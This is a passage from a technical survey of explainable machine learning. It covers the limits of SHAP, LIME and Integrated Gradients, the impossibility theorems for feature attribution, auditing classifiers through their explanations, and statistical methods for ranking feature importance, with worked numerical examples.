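| Is the feature necessary at this input? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Is it redundant at this input? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
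| Is it redundant at every input? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for coNP-complete problems, and researchers believe Π₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder still. For trees and neural networks, proving that a feature is redundant everywhere is easier than proving it for one input. The local proof can involve exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, whereas the global proof only requires checking whether any two inputs that differ only in that feature get different predictions. For a tree, an algorithm can do this by comparing pairs of leaves.

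The global question is hard even for a linear classifier, whose weights can be read directly, because a feature with a nonzero weight may never change a decision. Suppose four yes/no features have weights 4, 6, 10 and ½, and the model approves when the total exceeds 7.25. The first three can add up to 0, 4, 6, 10, 14, 16 or 20, and adding ½ never moves a total from below 7.25 to above it, so the fourth feature is redundant for every input. If the threshold were 10.25, the fourth feature would decide some cases, because the others can add up to exactly 10. Working out whether the last feature matters therefore means solving the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total.

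Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, replace the guarantee with a probability. They draw one input at random, draw a second that agrees with it on a set of features $K$, and score $K$ by the probability that the model gives both the same label. Income alone might nearly determine one applicant's result and still score poorly over all applicants. Their algorithm queries the model to find a set of at most $k$ features whose score is close to the best possible, if the features are independent. Its running time grows exponentially with $k$ but only polynomially with the total number of features. A high score shows that the chosen features usually determine the prediction, but the model may still use the others in rare cases.

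### What a nonzero SHAP value proves

Most people who explain a prediction use importance scores rather than sufficient reasons. If an interventional SHAP value is exact and nonzero, it proves that the model uses the feature. When a model ignores a feature, replacing that feature's value never changes the output, so every difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ in the formula is zero, and so is the SHAP value. A nonzero value therefore means that there are two inputs that differ only in this feature and get different outputs. An estimate is weaker evidence, because Kernel SHAP fits a regression to a sample of subsets and can give an unused feature a small nonzero score by chance.

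The two inputs may not be realistic, however. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, and the model is $f = 11x_1 - 10x_2$. On every real input, the output equals $x_1$. At the input (1, 1), the interventional SHAP values are 5.5 for $x_1$ and −5 for $x_2$. The formula depends on $x_2$, but you couldn't tell this from the model's outputs on real inputs. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland objected to interventional SHAP in risk management because it can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

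A feature with a nonzero SHAP value may also be irrelevant to the prediction being explained. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen while a relevant feature gets a value of zero. "Irrelevant" here applies to one input and corresponds to "redundant" as used above. In the switch model from the previous section, $x_1$ is redundant at the input $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = 1$, $s = 1$. Its SHAP value there is −0.45, which proves that the model uses $x_1$ for some inputs, but not that it uses $x_1$ for this one.

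A nonzero observational SHAP value doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, unless the features are independent. In the mortality model of Chen and colleagues, body mass index received credit even though the model didn't use it, and this changed the scores of the four features that the model did use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers consider credit for unused features helpful for finding proxies, but Chen and colleagues point out that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

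A zero doesn't prove that the model never uses the feature in either version, as the toy lender's applicant with an average income showed. Zero SHAP values across a whole data set would be stronger evidence, but still not proof in general.

### The impossibility theorems

People often want to know more than whether a model uses a feature. An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help their application, or a hospital whether a scanner's watermark affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot reliably answer such questions, even for small changes to the input they explain.

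The theorems cover any method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The method is linear if each feature in a model without interactions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, gets the score it would get if its own part $f_j$ were the whole model. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for observational SHAP but do not prove it.

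They treat the user's question as a statistical test. The user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds when one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and bases the decision only on the scores. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets ½ for each. A user who always accepts the first hypothesis gets a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. The theorem is that with a complete and linear method,

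$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

so in the worst case no way of reading the scores beats guessing.

The theorem assumes that the baseline distribution includes some values of the feature outside the small range. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation can represent such functions, but linear models can't.

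A one-feature example shows how the proof works. An applicant earns 60, and half of the baseline applicants earn 60 and half earn 100. Two models give these scores, with straight lines in between:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 55 |
| 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 55 | 45 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 |

Near this applicant, a slightly higher income raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B. Both models predict 50 for the applicant and average 40 over the baseline, so income gets a SHAP value of +10 in both. Integrated Gradients, with a reference income of 100, gives +20 in both. If both models predicted 70 instead of 30 at an income of 100, both SHAP values would be −10, even though neither model's behaviour near the applicant would change. Any attribution value is therefore compatible with any local behaviour. The +10 still proves that the model's output depends on income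 somewhere, but not whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower this applicant's score.

The gradient does distinguish the two models, since it is +0.5 in A and −0.5 in B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. It fails for larger ones, as in the earlier example of the function that rises and then goes flat.

The theorem covers the worst case, and trained models might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by averaging over very simple models, such as $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, the slope is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds ½. If the baseline has a mean of zero and $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$ is between ½ and 1, the SHAP value is $a(1 - \mathbb{E}[X^2]) - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds a threshold above 2. The two signs disagree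 whenever $a$ is between ½ and 2, which happens about 29% of the time. The published statement omits the zero-mean condition, but its proof relies on it.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets. Five were tabular (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three were image collections. For 20 test inputs per data set, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked if the scores could predict whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

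SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed close to random guessing.

The test of direction put SHAP at a greater disadvantage than the theorem requires. It used a score above a cut-off as a prediction that raising the feature would help. This rule would often fail even for a linear model such as the toy lender's, where an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for it even though raising that income would help. In a linear model, an analyst could recover the direction by dividing the score by the feature's value minus its average. The same problem may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its average. No feature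 value is below the minimum, so in a linear model the sign of the score would match the sign of the weight. The experiment is still relevant to common practice, because Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work in which researchers read the scores this way.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly. An analyst can find out whether a small increase in income would raise an applicant's score by increasing it in the input and running the model again. To look for any effect within a range, the analyst can try random values in that range. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature does, and the analyst wants to detect any effect of at least 0.01 as the feature increases by up to 0.05. If such an effect exists, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range, so eleven random tries would detect it with a probability of more than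 90%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially when several features may have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that similar reliability would take about 20,000 runs.

### Knowing what kind of model it is

One explanation can prove much more when the analyst already knows something about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider the set of functions the model might be. Within this set, they compare the functions that match the model's prediction at one input with those that match both the prediction and the explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second group is less complex than the first. They measure a group's complexity by how well its functions can fit random noise.

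By this standard, SHAP values are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Gradients are informative about a differentiable function if its slope and curvature are known to be small, but not about differentiable functions in general. Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations provide no tangible information about complex models, and they doubt that such explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

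That conclusion goes further than their definition supports. A nonzero interventional SHAP value rules out every function that ignores the feature. This proves that the model uses the feature, which may be what an auditor wants to know. But the remaining functions can be just as complex as before, so the explanation still counts as uninformative under the definition. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how smooth or simple their model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

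*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows how much such knowledge can help. An auditor cannot see the model but can submit inputs, and the model's owner returns a prediction and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether there is any responsive pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest and get different predictions.

If the auditor knows that the classifier is linear, one counterfactual explanation is enough to prove which features it uses and which it ignores. A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that would receive the other decision. For a linear classifier, the shortest route across the decision boundary is at right angles to it, so the change in each feature is proportional to its weight. Suppose the toy lender approves scores above 75 and refuses an applicant with an income of 60 and four missed payments, whose score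 is 72. The closest approved input has an income about 0.35 higher and about 1.41 fewer missed payments, which is the same ratio as the weights, 0.5 and −2. A postcode with a weight of zero wouldn't change at all.

The proof requires the model's owner to be honest and to provide the exact closest point, even if it includes an impossible value such as 2.59 missed payments. A method that rounds the values or is designed to change few features could leave a used feature unchanged. The inputs must also be able to take any numerical value because, as the earlier example showed, a yes/no feature may have a nonzero weight that never affects a decision.

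Other explanations, such as anchors, help less. An anchor is a rule describing a region of inputs that mostly get the same prediction. In the worst case, an auditor of a linear classifier learns nothing from anchors beyond what the predictions already show. But in an experiment on census income data, more typical anchors let the auditor learn the weights equally well with less than half as many queries.

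For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path from the root to the leaf that the input reached. If the feature of interest is on the path, the auditor can stop, because the tree uses it. Otherwise, the auditor changes the input to take a different branch and queries the tree again. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes, but the average was much lower in tests on real data. Auditors needed an average of 11 queries to find gender in a census income tree with 188 nodes, and 54 to find sex in a credit tree with 1,030 nodes. These averages measure only how quickly an auditor can prove that a tree uses a feature, because every tree in the tests did. To prove that a tree doesn't use a feature, the auditor would have to see every path.

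### Testing random pairs

An auditor who knows nothing about the model can still test pairs of inputs at random. For each pair, the auditor takes an input, changes only the feature of interest, and compares the two predictions. A single difference proves that the model uses the feature. If there is no difference in $n$ pairs, the auditor can put a limit on how common responsive pairs are. Suppose at least 1% of all pairs are responsive. The probability of missing them all is then at most $0.99^n$, and the auditor wants this to be no more than 5%:

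$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

If the auditor tests 299 pairs, which takes 598 predictions, and none shows a difference, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of pairs are responsive. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 2,995 pairs. No finite number of pairs would prove that an arbitrary model has no responsive pairs, but a limit like this may be enough for a lender or regulator.

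The result applies only to the distribution from which the auditor draws the pairs. An auditor who changes one feature of real applicants measures how often that feature matters for people like them, but one who draws every feature at random may test mostly unrealistic combinations.

This test took an average of 905 queries to find an effect on the 1,030-node credit tree, compared with 54 for the tree auditor, which used decision paths. However, it doesn't depend on the owner's explanations being true. Yadav and colleagues calculate that checking an anchor's stated accuracy to within a margin $\Delta$ takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, whereas finding an effect that occurs in a share $\Delta$ of pairs takes a number proportional to $1/\Delta$. They recommend testing random pairs, instead of using anchors and checking them, when the owner might give false explanations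 but has to give correct predictions.

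## Averaging local scores into a global ranking

Showing that one feature matters more than another requires scores from many inputs and a rule for combining them. The usual rule is to average the absolute values of the scores, but other reasonable rules can rank the same features differently.

### The aggregate SHAP value

The aggregate SHAP value of feature $i$ over $n$ inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ is

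$$\Phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\bigr|.$$

Without the absolute value, positive and negative scores would cancel. Suppose a model returns $x_1 x_2$, and the two features are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1. Learning one feature leaves the expected output at 0, because the other still averages zero. Learning the other as well moves it to $x_1x_2$. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over both orders, so each feature's SHAP value is $x_1x_2/2$, which is +0.5 for half of inputs and −0.5 for the rest. The signed values average zero even though the two features fully determine the output, while the absolute values average 0.5.

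The same cancellation happens in every model with independent features if the analyst averages SHAP values over the baseline distribution. The mean of $v(S)$ over all inputs is then the average prediction, whichever features are in $S$, so every difference in the SHAP formula averages to zero. The signed average is therefore zero for every feature, regardless of its importance.

In a linear model with independent features, a feature's aggregate SHAP value is the size of its weight times its average distance from its mean. For the three applicants to the toy lender in the earlier table, this is 10 for income and about 2.7 for missed payments. In another pool, where incomes differed from the mean by only 3 on average and missed payments by 1, income would get 1.5 and missed payments 2. The ranking would reverse although the lender's formula is the same, because the ranking depends on the population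 as well as the model.

Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, questions whether this average measures importance at all. In decision theory, the importance of a feature in a weighted sum is its weight. A student's average grade, for example, weights each course by its credits, regardless of other students' grades. SHAP values would instead show how each grade compares with those of other students. If everybody got the same grade in a course worth a third of the credits, the course's aggregate SHAP value would be zero.

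Främling prefers to vary one feature across its possible values while holding the others fixed, then divide the resulting range of outputs by the model's full output range. This measures how much the feature could change the output, whereas the aggregate SHAP value measures how much the feature contributes to differences among actual inputs. An auditor might want either, but Främling's measure can depend on extreme values that hardly anyone has.

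The switch model from earlier returns $x_1$ for 90% of inputs and $x_2$ for the other 10%. Its aggregate SHAP values are

$$\Phi_1 = 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90, \qquad \Phi_2 = 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 0.10,$$

and the switch itself gets 0.09. The chart correctly puts $x_1$ first for the population as a whole. However, nobody could tell from it that one input in ten gets an output that doesn't depend on $x_1$ at all. The linear model $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.5s$ would produce exactly the same three bars, and in that model $x_1$ has nine times the weight of $x_2$ for every input.

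### Other summaries of the same scores

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compared the mean absolute value with three other summaries of a feature's SHAP values. The range is the difference between the feature's highest and lowest values, so a single unusual input can make it large. The typical range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which leaves out the most extreme values. The frequency in the top three is the share of inputs for which the feature has one of the three largest absolute values.

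They applied all four to a model trained on 1994 US census data, which predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%. This can happen when a feature has very large scores for a few people. A feature that scores 4 for a tenth of the population and 0.1 for everyone else has a mean of 0.49, which is higher than that of a feature that scores 0.43 for everyone.

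Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value and second by range, because a few people in the data had unusually high losses. In a second model, which predicts the risk of death from health survey data, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also ranked highly by typical range. This suggests that the white cell count matters for more people.

The switch model shows how much the choice of summary can matter. The table also includes the mean squared SHAP value, another common summary. It uses first place instead of the top three because the model has only three features.

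| Feature | Mean absolute value | Mean squared value | Range | Share of inputs where it ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.90 | 0.833 | 1.9 | 90% |
| $x_2$ | 0.10 | 0.033 | 1.1 | 5% |
| Switch | 0.09 | 0.045 | 1.8 | 5% |

The switch ranks last by mean absolute value but second by mean squared value, because squaring gives more weight to rare, large scores. By range, it almost ties with $x_1$. Each column correctly summarizes the same set of exact SHAP values, so a claim that $x_2$ matters more than the switch is incomplete until the analyst names the measure.

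Okeson and colleagues began by interviewing ten developers in fields such as medicine, finance and retail in the summer of 2020. Nine had used SHAP. The interviews were about interpretability tools in general, but all ten said they used rankings by mean absolute value. They used them to check that a model's top features looked sensible, to decide which features to study further and to explain the model to other people. Some already knew that an average can miss a feature that is rarely present but has a large effect when it is. One called ranking features a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things", but still found it useful for checking whether a model relied on reasonable features.

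Seven of the ten returned for the main study that summer. Four examined the census model and three the health model. Each first saw a notebook with the standard ranking and plots of the individual scores, then a second that added the other three rankings. With each notebook, they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone who wasn't a machine learning developer, and what they would do next to debug it.

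With the standard ranking, most participants based their account of the model on a few top features. The additional rankings made them less certain. One said the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is", and another no longer knew which ranking to trust. Three looked for features that ranked highly on every list, and five investigated, or said they would investigate, why the lists disagreed. One of the five traced the high average for capital gain to outliers. Another participant, following up on the frequency ranking, found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is implausibly low and probably a data error.

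Okeson and colleagues had hoped to reduce confidence in the simple ranking, so they counted the added uncertainty as a success. But the study did not score participants' answers against the model's actual behaviour, so it can't show that they understood the model better. All seven saw the notebooks in the same order, in sessions of about an hour, so some of their doubts may have come from looking for longer. The plots in the first notebook contained much of the same information but had not stopped participants from being overconfident. Several worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in ordinary work.

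### LIME's global importance and submodular pick

Text raises another problem, because most words appear in only a few documents. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues defined the global importance of word $j$ as

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |W_{ij}|},$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the word's weight in the explanation of document $i$. They left the equivalent formula for images to future work, because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

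They used these scores in submodular pick, their algorithm for choosing which explanations to show a user. It looks for the set $V$ of at most $B$ documents that maximises

$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,W_{ij} \neq 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\,\bigr]\, I_j.$$

This is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one chosen explanation. A word counts only once, so a second explanation with the same words adds nothing. The square root in $I_j$ reduces the advantage of very common words in this sum without changing the order of the words.

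Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the algorithm repeatedly adds whichever explanation increases the total most. The result is always at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible total. In an example with five documents and five words, the algorithm picks the second document, skips the third, which adds no new words, and then picks the fifth. The two explanations together contain four of the five words.

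Ribeiro and colleagues compared submodular pick with showing randomly chosen explanations. In a simulation, they added ten artificial features related to the correct label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests with almost equal validation accuracy but test accuracy that differed by at least five percentage points. A simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that relied on such features. With LIME explanations, submodular pick led the user to the forest with higher test accuracy more often than random selection did, especially when the user saw only a few examples.

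They also asked people recruited online to choose between two classifiers that separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One had learned from the original posts and the other from a version that left out many words that would not help on new text. On the original test posts, the first classifier was 94.0% accurate and the second 88.6%. On a new collection of religious and atheist websites, the first was 57.3% accurate and the second 69.0%. Each person saw six explained documents with up to six words highlighted in each. Most chose the second classifier, which worked better on new text, and they did so more often when submodular pick selected the documents than when the selection was random. In a further test, people marked unhelpful words for deletion over three rounds of retraining. Submodular pick again did better than random selection, leading to classifiers that were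 more accurate on the new websites.

### Do the top-ranked words affect predictions?

Those experiments tested which documents to show people, but not the importance scores used to choose them. Van der Linden and colleagues tested the scores in 2019. They point out that LIME's formula assumes that a larger weight means a larger effect, even when the weights come from different documents, and that more frequent words have more effect. The first assumption is doubtful because the size of a weight also depends on the number of words in the explanation and on the prediction being explained.

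They focused on the second assumption. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.01 in each of 10,000 documents and "hockey" has a weight of 0.4 in each of 100. LIME's global importance is 10 for "the" and about 6.3 for "hockey", although the weight of "hockey" in a document is 40 times that of "the".

Their first alternative divides the sum of absolute weights by the number of documents in which the word has a non-zero weight:

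$$I_j^{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{\#\{i : W_{ij} \neq 0\}}.$$

Averaging assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. A word that strongly indicates one topic but matters little in posts about other topics will get a low average. A word that occurs only once gets its rank from a single LIME weight, which may be unstable.

The second alternative favours words whose importance is concentrated in one class. It calculates how a word's LIME importance is distributed across the classes and takes the entropy $H_j$ of that distribution, which is low when one class has nearly all of it. The score is then

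$$I_j^{H} = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j,$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. A word like "the", which has some weight in every class, gets a score close to zero.

To compare the three rankings, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from each test document in order of their global rank. After each deletion, they recorded how far the probability of the originally predicted class had fallen. If $x^k$ is the document after $k$ deletions and $f$ gives that probability, the result after up to $K$ deletions is

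$$\frac{1}{K+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{K} \bigl[f(x^0) - f(x^k)\bigr] \right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the test documents. A good ranking should produce a steep rise with the first few deletions.

One data set had 3,000 sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews, which a recurrent neural network (LSTM) classified as positive or negative with 85% accuracy. The other had about 20,000 newsgroup posts on 20 topics, which a convolutional network classified with about 75% accuracy. On both, LIME's ranking did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and its first few deletions had no more effect than random ones. The simple average and the entropy-weighted score both did clearly better than LIME's ranking, with the average slightly ahead on the reviews and the entropy-weighted score ahead on the newsgroups. LIME's top words for each newsgroup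 topic included common words and punctuation marks.

These networks are small by today's standards, and deleting dozens of words produces text unlike their training data. But LIME's ranking favors common words mainly because it adds up a weight for every occurrence, which would affect newer models too. The problem only arises with features that are often absent. In a table where every applicant has an income, dividing SHAP totals by the number of applicants doesn't change the ranking.

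Later work tried to improve how explanations are selected. In *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020) treat each local explanation as a simple model that applies within a fixed distance of one input. They use integer programming to choose at most $K$ of these models so that together they apply to as many inputs as possible. Each must match the original model's predictions at some minimum rate on the inputs it covers. Submodular pick has no such requirement and counts the features a user sees instead of the inputs an explanation applies to.

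Li and colleagues tested the method on data about Parkinson's disease and older people's physical activity. On problems with more than two classes, the explanations it selected matched about 90% of the model's predictions but covered only 40–50% of the inputs. Existing global methods matched 70% and covered every input. A claim based on the selected explanations would therefore not extend to the whole model, because they left at least half of the inputs unexplained.

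### How many inputs a ranking needs

Even with the right summary, a ranking from a sample can differ from the ranking over the whole population. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) trained one boosted-tree model to predict bicycle rentals, then ranked its features by aggregate SHAP value in each of 1,000 separate samples of 50 inputs. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, which placed working day and month differently, appeared in 29.1%.

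Their method gives each feature a range of possible ranks. For every pair of features, it takes the difference between their absolute SHAP values on each input and tests whether the average difference could be zero. If $\bar d$ is the average of $n$ differences and $s_d$ is their standard deviation, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}.$$

The method then makes the tests stricter to allow for the number of pairs. A feature's best possible rank is one more than the number of features that score significantly higher, and its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number that score significantly lower. With 90% confidence, all the true ranks lie within these limits at once. For one sample of 50 inputs to the bicycle model, the results were:

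| Feature | Aggregate SHAP value | Observed rank | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 4 | 3–5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 5 | 4–5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 | 7 |

Fifty inputs were enough to place four of the seven features exactly. The number needed to rank two features depends on the gap between their average scores and how much their scores vary. In the switch model, $x_2$ leads the switch by only 0.01 on average, while the difference between their absolute scores has a standard deviation of about 0.15. This lead reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, at about 900 inputs. Even then, a test would detect the lead only about half the time.

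In most of Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the ranges contained all the true ranks almost every time, so they were wider than necessary. The method failed when features had extremely large scores on a few inputs. In a simulation with 30 such features, the standard version captured every true rank in only 8% of samples of 100 inputs and 1% of samples of 500 or more. A version based on resampling did better, but its success rate fell from 63% with 100 inputs to 14% with 3,000. Capital gain in the census model has this kind of distribution, so a narrow range of ranks for it could be misleading. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend replacing the ordinary test with a more robust one in such cases.

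*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents a less conservative test for analysts who care only about the top of the list. It checks whether the first feature is reliably ahead of all the others, then whether the second is reliably ahead of those below it, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It accounts for the chance that the leading feature came first by luck, so it doesn't need a separate correction for every pair.

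Their theory covers averages over many inputs, but their experiments used the random error in explanations of single predictions. On the German Credit data, the test generally confirmed more ranks than Neuhof and Benjamini's method. But with a 5% error rate, it could not confirm the top feature for more than a quarter of inputs. The theory also assumes that the features' scores vary independently, which is generally untrue of averages over the same inputs. The test's error rates still stayed within their stated limits with Kernel SHAP, where the scores can also be correlated.

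When two features are too close to separate, an analyst can report groups instead of a full order. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) suggests this for tree models whose leaf values are uncertain. For example, features 1 and 2 may both rank reliably above feature 3 even if the order between them is unclear. For the bicycle model, temperature, working day and month could form one group below hour and year.

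### Errors that more inputs do not remove

Neuhof and Benjamini assume exact SHAP values. If the software estimates them, random errors can inflate the average, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. Suppose a model ignores a feature, and the estimates of that feature's SHAP values have normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The feature's aggregate SHAP value will then approach about $0.8\sigma$, instead of zero, as the number of inputs grows. Reducing this inflation requires a more precise estimate for each input.

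The baseline distribution can also be uncertain. For one input to a housing model, *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) calculated an interval of possible SHAP values for each feature, using a range of distributions compatible with a sample of the data. When the sample was 0.4% of the data, the intervals for median income and proximity to the ocean overlapped, so either could have ranked first. At 6.4%, proximity to the ocean clearly ranked first.

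When people use the ranking to learn about the world, the model's own errors also matter. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) defines SHAP values for the true average outcome given the features, $\mu_0(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, instead of for a trained model's predictions. If an analyst estimates $\mu_0$ with a model and averages the model's SHAP values, the model's errors carry over into the average. An ordinary confidence interval would be valid only if those errors shrank faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is generally impossible.

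Whitehouse and colleagues add terms that cancel the main effect of these errors, and provide the first confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values of $\mu_0$. The absolute value is harder to handle because it has a sharp corner at zero, and a feature may have no effect for many people. They replace $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$ and increase $\beta$ with the sample size to improve the approximation. A lender needs the correction to learn which characteristics predict default, but not to learn what its model relies on.

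## Whether a low average shows that a feature is unused

An aggregate SHAP value close to zero is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a feature, because the aggregate is an average and the claim has to hold for every input in some stated set. Analysts may still draw this conclusion about features at the bottom of a SHAP ranking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues worked out when the conclusion follows and how to change the calculation so that it does.

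### How people use low scores

Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten recent papers from environmental, physical and medical science that interpret a model through aggregate SHAP values. One, on wastewater treatment, examined the top 4 of 32 features more closely. Another, *Explainable machine learning framework to predict personalized physiological aging*, focused on the top 20 of 48 variables, which made up 76% of the total SHAP contribution. The other 28 averaged less than 1% each. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that researchers often mention dropping the low-ranked features in papers like these but are careful about doing it.

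Some recent clinical studies drop features with low average importance. Xiang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning model for automated assessment of neonates at risk*, graded how well newborns crawl to the mother's breast. They had 140 candidate features and only 94 mother-infant pairs for training, so they used mean absolute SHAP values to shorten the list. Ji, Hu and Li (2026), in *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting the risk of in-hospital death*, used SHAP importance rankings to cut a model for brain-injury patients from 17 features to 11.

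*Prognostic value of stress hyperglycemia ratio, hemoglobin glycation index, and glycemic variability* describes a model that predicts an irregular heartbeat after surgery. Three variables had average SHAP values of about zero, so the researchers removed them and retrained the model, and its accuracy didn't change. Retraining is a reasonable way to test whether a smaller model is good enough, but it doesn't show whether the first model used the three variables. One of them was the INR, a standardised form of prothrombin time, which stayed in the model. The first model could have used the INR, and the retrained model could have used prothrombin time instead.

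### A ring of data with zero scores

For an existing model, Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that a feature can be discarded over a set of inputs if inputs in the set that differ only in that feature always get the same output. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring in the plane. A horizontal line through the ring crosses it on both sides, so two data points can have the same value of feature 2 but different values of feature 1. The model gives such points different outputs, so feature 1 can't be discarded. Yet its interventional SHAP value is exactly zero everywhere on the ring, so its average is zero too.

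They found the function with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. They divided the plane into cells and gave the function one value per cell. SHAP values are linear in those values, so requiring feature 1 to score zero in every cell that contains data gives a set of linear constraints. Under those constraints, the program finds the function whose output differs most between two cells that differ only in feature 1.

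A ring of four points is small enough to check by hand. Let the model be $f = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2)$, and let the data consist of the four points in bold, all equally common:

| | $x_1=-1$ | $x_1=0$ | $x_1=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2=1$ | 3 | **0** | −3 |
| $x_2=0$ | **−1** | 0 | **1** |
| $x_2=-1$ | 3 | **0** | −3 |

The output equals $x_1$ at every data point. The average output is 0, and each feature is 0 half the time, −1 a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time.

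At the point (1, 0), if $x_1$ comes first in the ordering, SHAP sets it to 1 and draws $x_2$ from its own distribution. The expected output is then $\tfrac14(-3) + \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac14(-3) = -1$, a change of −1 from the average. If $x_2$ comes first, the expected output stays at 0, and adding $x_1$ then raises it to 1. The two changes cancel, so the SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero. At (−1, 0) the changes have the opposite signs and also cancel, and at the other two points both changes are zero.

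SHAP attributes the output entirely to feature 2 instead, with values of 1 and −1 at the two points where the output isn't zero. The aggregate SHAP values are 0.5 for feature 2 and 0 for feature 1. A simpler model, $f = x_1$, has the same output at all four data points, but its aggregate values are swapped. An analyst who discarded feature 1 because of its low score in the first model would lose the only feature needed to reproduce that model's outputs on the data.

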